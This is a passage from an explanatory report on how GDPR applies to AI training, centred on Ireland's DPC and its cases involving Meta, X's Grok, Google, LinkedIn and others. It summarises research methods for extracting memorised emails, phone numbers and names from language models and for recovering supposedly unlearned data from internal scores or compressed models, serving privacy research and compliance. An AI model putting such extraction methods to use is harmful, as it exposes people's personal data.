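Other German regulators have been less categorical than Hamburg's. Baden-Württemberg's regulator considers that numerically coded data may identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. An Irish company should in any case use the EDPB's test, since the DPC asked for it.

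### Evidence on extraction

Some recent experiments suggest that models retain more than general patterns. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers extracted two whole novels almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), researchers reconstructed a heavily memorised book from a single opening passage. But famous books are likely to appear in training data many more times than most people's phone numbers.

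The experiment in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) is more relevant to personal data. The researchers sent an older open model, GPT-J-6B, 5,000 prompts that contained no personal details. On average, its replies included 374 different email addresses from its training data. The researchers needed the training data to verify the addresses, as the HmbBfDI would expect, but they needed no special skill or access to collect them. Someone who sees their own address in an answer can also recognise it without checking the training data.

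Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, give the best evidence for Hamburg's caution. They tested models in 32 languages by supplying the text that came just before an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model completed about 1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers. Most of these successes occurred when the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as a fax number that differed by a digit or two. Without such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero. Earlier studies may well have exaggerated the risk, but the EDPB's test protects each person in the data, and a few people's details can still come out even when the average rate is low.

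Fine-tuning on internal records may carry more risk. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned models on hospital records in which patients' names were irrelevant to the task (*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, 2026). They correctly extracted names from one small model 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, though both totals covered only 15 different names. With some larger models, the number of correct extractions fell.

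Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found that memorisation increases when the dataset is small and when training continues after the model has stopped improving on new text. Stopping earlier helps, but least with rare and unpredictable details, which make up much sensitive information. Their training method compares the model with a second one trained on the other half of the data, and penalises the first when it is much more confident than the second about a particular token. In tests on student essays and clinical cases, this reduced memorisation almost to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of performance.

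So the wholesaler's model is unlikely to count as anonymous, because it was trained on a small set of emails about identifiable people. Restricting the model to staff keeps out most outside attackers, but the sales manager's former colleagues can still use it, and they are the people most likely to ask about the manager by name.

### Evidence on removal

The strict standard for unlearning is a model statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the data. Most methods only approximate this, and some do worse than they appear to. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught a model the details of 400 invented people and then applied five unlearning methods. After one of them, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But the researchers could still recover up to 97% of the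 postcodes from the model's internal scores, because unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the rankings.

This kind of recovery requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted service usually lack. It is a bigger concern if the wholesaler runs the model itself or gives copies to others.

Companies often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. *DurableUn* (2026) warns that this can bring back data the model had apparently unlearned, so a regulator could approve the full version while customers use a compressed one that leaks. Hu and colleagues found that compression recovered little of the private information in their tests, so the effect seems to vary. A company should therefore test the version its customers use.

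The wholesaler's most reliable way to meet the sales manager's request is to repeat the fine-tuning without her emails. This costs far less than training a language model from scratch, but a company that receives frequent requests would have to do it often. In the meantime, a filter could block answers about her. If the HmbBfDI were right, the filter and the deletions elsewhere would be enough.

### If the supplier trained its model unlawfully

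The two regulators also disagree about who bears the consequences of unlawful training. The HmbBfDI considers only the developer responsible, so a deployer can lawfully use the model. The EDPB agrees that unlawful training should not affect later use if the model is anonymous, but does not accept the supplier's word as sufficient proof of anonymity.

If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the deployer to have appropriately assessed whether the supplier trained it lawfully. The deployer should consider where the data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The assessment has to be more thorough the more risk the model's use poses to the people in the training data. Suppliers of high-risk AI systems must declare under the EU's AI Act that they comply with data protection law, and regulators may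 take this declaration into account, but it is not conclusive.

A deployer's use of a model may still be lawful even if the model is found to have been trained unlawfully. A deployer relying on legitimate interests has to weigh that finding in the balancing test, as well as how serious the breach was and whether technical safeguards stop the model from outputting the data. The wholesaler would face a similar question about its own fine-tuning if it had no legal basis for using the sales emails.

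Findings can also change. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court later set the decision aside, as Xu and colleagues note. A deployer that checked only once would have had an out-of-date assessment, so it makes sense to check again when a case is appealed or a supplier replaces its model.

The deployer also has a practical reason to check, because regulators can order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole training set or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. A wholesaler that built its assistant on an erased model would need another model, so its contract and software should allow it to switch.

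## How the advice compares with the DPC's enforcement

Regulators can order a developer to erase a model, but most of the DPC's AI cases have ended well before that stage, when the company agreed to pause or change its plans. Some of these agreements bind the company more firmly than others, depending on which tool the DPC used.

| Tool | What it can compel | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Nothing by itself | The July 2024 text |
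| Supervision: talks with a company, usually before launch | Nothing directly, though the DPC can turn to a stronger tool if the company ignores its recommendations | Meta, LinkedIn, OpenAI |
| Urgent High Court application under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 | A court order suspending, restricting or prohibiting processing | X, August 2024 |
| Statutory inquiry | Information and documents | Google's PaLM 2, X's Grok |
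| Decision | A reprimand, a fine, or an order to change or stop the processing, all open to appeal | None on AI training by the end of 2025 |

### Meta's public posts

In June 2024, a month before it published the guidance, the DPC asked Meta to delay training its language model on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Meta agreed, and sent the DPC updated documents in February 2025. Training began in May 2025. By then, according to the DPC's annual report for 2025, Meta had notified all its users, simplified its objection form and given people longer to switch old posts from public to private. It had also updated its measures for de-identifying and filtering the data.

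Several of these changes concern the right to object, which the guidance left out, but they mainly help people with accounts. A woman who has never joined Facebook would not have received a notification, even if her cousin had named her in public posts.

A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May 2025. After a summary examination, it found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests and noted that this matched the DPC's assessment. But the DPC states in its annual report that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data. The court seems to have given the DPC's decision not to intervene more weight than the DPC does. The ruling was on an urgent application, so a court hearing the full case could still disagree.

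The DPC is continuing to monitor Meta, which has to report on its safeguards once it has completed a training run with European data.

### X and Google

When the DPC went to court in August 2024, X had already used its European users' public posts to train its Grok models. This was the DPC's first use of section 134, according to William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report*. The application concerned posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August. Within days X undertook to stop using them for training, and on 4 September it made the undertaking permanent and the DPC dropped the case.

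An undertaking to a court is stronger than a promise to a regulator, because breaking it can be contempt of court. But this undertaking covers only about three months of posts, and no judge decided whether the training was lawful. The DPC put the wider legal questions to the EDPB on the same day.

Later that month, the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google should have carried out a DPIA before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, a language model released in 2023. The guidance had said only that a provider's plans "may require" a DPIA. A finding against Google would make the obligation much clearer for other developers of general-purpose models. The inquiry still seems to be open, since the 2025 annual report doesn't list it among the year's decisions or the inquiries that reached a key stage. Google has since replaced PaLM 2 with its Gemini models, so a decision would now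 matter mainly as a precedent.

In April 2025 the DPC opened a broader inquiry into X's use of public posts to develop Grok. It covers the questions that the 2024 court case left undecided, including whether the training was lawful and compatible with the purpose for which X collected the posts, and whether X told users enough about it. By the end of 2025 X had answered several rounds of questions, but the DPC was still gathering information. The DPC does not appear to have announced a decision since.

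A second Grok inquiry concerns the model's output. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026), users discovered in January 2026 that Grok could turn ordinary photos into sexualised images of real people, reportedly including minors, without their consent. The DPC opened the inquiry into X the following month, and it too appears to be unfinished. The guidance would have been little help here because its warnings about output mostly concern inaccuracy, bias and memorised data, while this harm came from users deliberately asking for the images.

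### AI agents and private messages

In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training models on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. EconoTimes described only a request, but Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* said X was not allowed to use the data for now, which sounds like a ban.

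The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) followed on 4 December. The DPC declared that training on private communications breaches the GDPR, and said that several unnamed companies had committed to drop plans to train on messages extracted by their agents or similar tools.

This is the DPC's firmest public position on AI training so far, and much more direct than anything in the guidance, but it is not a decision. If a company breaks its commitment, the DPC will have to use its formal powers, for example by opening an inquiry or going to the High Court, and the company can then argue that the DPC is wrong about the law.

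The statement also leaves some cases open. Suppose a man gives an agent access to his email, and it reads a message from his sister about her divorce. The statement clearly covers training on that message. It may not apply if he copies the message into a chatbot himself, because the tool has not extracted it from his account. His sister is unaware in both cases, and it is hard to see why the law should protect her in only one of them.

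The DPC said less about special category data. Companies may not train on it "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which the law already required. Several companies have promised not to use such data, and talks with them are continuing.

### What the DPC finds when it talks to companies

In September 2026 the DPC published a review of its supervision of AI. Between 2021 and 2025 the regulator dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included Apple, Deepseek, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, and the products ranged from language models to facial recognition. Most of these engagements led to recommendations. The DPC reports significant improvements in companies' legal bases, transparency, data minimisation and protection of children.

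Transparency was a frequent problem. Woollacott (2026) wrote in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of the supervision function's "decisions" involved it. The figure almost certainly refers to recommendations, because the review's charts count the issues cited in the DPC's recommendations, and the supervision function does not issue formal decisions. It should not be read as a rate of infringement, since the DPC often makes recommendations before a product has processed anyone's data.

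Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate. For example, fraudsters may be able to evade a detection system if they learn how it works. According to Woollacott, the DPC replied that explaining the processing afterwards does not remove the duty to explain it beforehand. A bank could presumably satisfy both concerns by telling customers that software screens their payments, but not what triggers an alert. The DPC also told companies not to rely on notices that are hard to find or that relate to features people don't use.

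The other main concern was how companies use legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training. The DPC's review describes the same three-part test as the EDPB and pays particular attention to children. The DPC has let Meta and LinkedIn go ahead with training without endorsing it. The Meta case shows most clearly how the DPC treats the right to object, because there it secured longer notice and an objection form that worked in the apps and in every European country.

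The annual report gives more detail on three cases from 2025:

- **LinkedIn** told the DPC in March that it planned to train its own generative models on members' data from November. After the DPC raised concerns, it cut both the types of data and the period they covered. It also improved its opt-out notices, strengthened its measures to exclude under-18s and added filters for sensitive content, including trade union pages.
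- **OpenAI** told the DPC in February about ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flight prices or book a restaurant table for a user. The DPC asked for a technical demonstration of its safeguards. OpenAI then rewrote its help page and added notices telling users to monitor the agent. It launched the product in July.
- **Etsy** wanted a customer support chatbot built on another company's product, which made it a deployer. At the DPC's request, it linked the chatbot's greeting to a help page and stated in its privacy policy how long it keeps chat transcripts.

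The LinkedIn case is the best evidence that early talks can change a product, because the company ended up using less personal data. The changes listed for OpenAI and Etsy mostly affected what those companies told people. All three accounts come from the DPC, and outsiders cannot compare the companies' original plans with what they launched.

These cases also show that the DPC's practice has moved beyond its 2024 advice. The guidance covers retention periods, which were an issue in Etsy's case. But it does not cover special category data, on which the DPC pressed LinkedIn, or the right to object, on which it pressed Meta.

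### Talks or penalties?

The DPC openly prefers to handle AI through talks. Its *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), an entry for an international privacy award, describes its strategy as "engagement driven".

The annual figures are consistent with this. In 2025 the DPC recorded 1,222 supervision engagements, of which 498 were in the multinational technology sector. It issued ten final decisions, none of them on AI training, and had 87 statutory inquiries open at the end of the year. These numbers are not directly comparable, because one large inquiry can take far more work than dozens of engagements. The DPC initiated 200 of the 352 engagements directly related to technology companies, so the figures don't mean that companies control the process.

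LinkedIn is a better comparison because the DPC has used both approaches with it. A French non-profit complained in 2018 about LinkedIn's targeted advertising. *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (O'Brien, 2026) explains that the DPC found users had not validly consented. The DPC also rejected LinkedIn's reliance on contract and legitimate interests, and in October 2024 it fined the company €310 million. LinkedIn appealed, and at the end of 2025 the High Court had not even decided what kind of appeal the law allows. The talks about AI training took about eight months and changed LinkedIn's plans before it used any data. But they produced only a short summary that doesn't explain how LinkedIn justified relying on legitimate interests, while the advertising case produced a public decision that other companies can study.

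The DPC does confront technology companies. In April 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China, and it also went to court against X over Grok. On AI, it has tended to negotiate with companies that consult it before they start using personal data, and to keep court action and inquiries for companies that have already used it.

Privacy groups have long wanted the DPC to investigate more. noyb went to the Irish High Court over issues it said the DPC had failed to examine in complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but withdrew the case in January 2025 and agreed to pay part of the DPC's costs. Later that month, the EU's General Court rejected the DPC's argument that the EDPB could not order it to open new investigations. The EDPB had told the DPC to investigate how the same three services used special category data.

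That ruling strengthens the critics' case on AI. Other regulators can push for a wider investigation by objecting to a draft decision, but supervision doesn't produce draft decisions. The DPC says it works closely with its European counterparts during supervision, but they have no formal vote on the outcome.

### Unpaid fines

Critics also point to how little companies have paid of their fines. The DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and companies have paid barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Recent cases explain only part of the gap. By early 2026, companies had paid €17 million of the just over €1 billion in fines from 2022, TheStory.ie (2026) reported.

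The DPC replies that it is not allowed to collect the rest. According to its list of fines, a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. If the company appeals, the DPC cannot collect until the appeal is over. Once the fine is confirmed, the company has 28 days to pay, and the money goes to the Irish state. Confirmation can be quick when nobody objects. The DPC fined the City of Dublin Education and Training Board €125,000 in June 2025, and a court confirmed the fine that December.

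This is a good answer to the charge that the DPC is lenient, since a lenient regulator would not have imposed €4.5 billion in fines. It is less reassuring about deterrence, because a large company can keep the money for years while it appeals. Litigation can also delay orders. The DPC ordered TikTok to suspend its data transfers to China if it did not comply within six months, but the High Court put the order on hold in November 2025. By June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). For a company launching an AI product, a request from the DPC in the weeks before launch may well matter more than a fine it might have to pay in the 2030s.

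The DPC has probably not yet issued a fine over AI training. None of its fines up to the end of 2025 concerned AI training, and the total value of its fines had hardly changed by April 2026. The September 2026 fine on Google might, because the PaLM 2 inquiry is also about Google. However, the total rose by roughly €450 million between April and September, and a missing DPIA would be a surprising reason for a fine anywhere near that size.

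### Powers under the AI Act and Irish law

The EU's AI Act gives the DPC a further, limited role as one of 15 authorities supervising compliance in Ireland (The Irish Times, 2026). Under Article 88, only the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. If a company trains a language model on personal data unlawfully, the DPC therefore still has to act under the GDPR.

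The AI Act could help the DPC more with AI products that make or influence decisions about people. Article 77 lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, including the DPC, demand the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether a system has infringed people's rights, the DPC can ask the responsible market surveillance authority to arrange a test. An employer who bought such software may know very little about how it scores applicants, so the supplier's documents could be valuable evidence in a GDPR case.

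The DPC can also now reprimand a company while handling an individual complaint. Before amendments to the Data Protection Act 2018, it had to hold a statutory inquiry first. Someone whose former employer refuses to delete her data from a chatbot's logs might now get a formal finding without waiting for a full inquiry. The DPC can also order an organisation to comply with a request without holding an inquiry. Its annual report describes a February 2024 enforcement notice that directed the Houses of the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, to answer a request for access to personal data. The DPC still needs to hold an inquiry before it can impose a fine.
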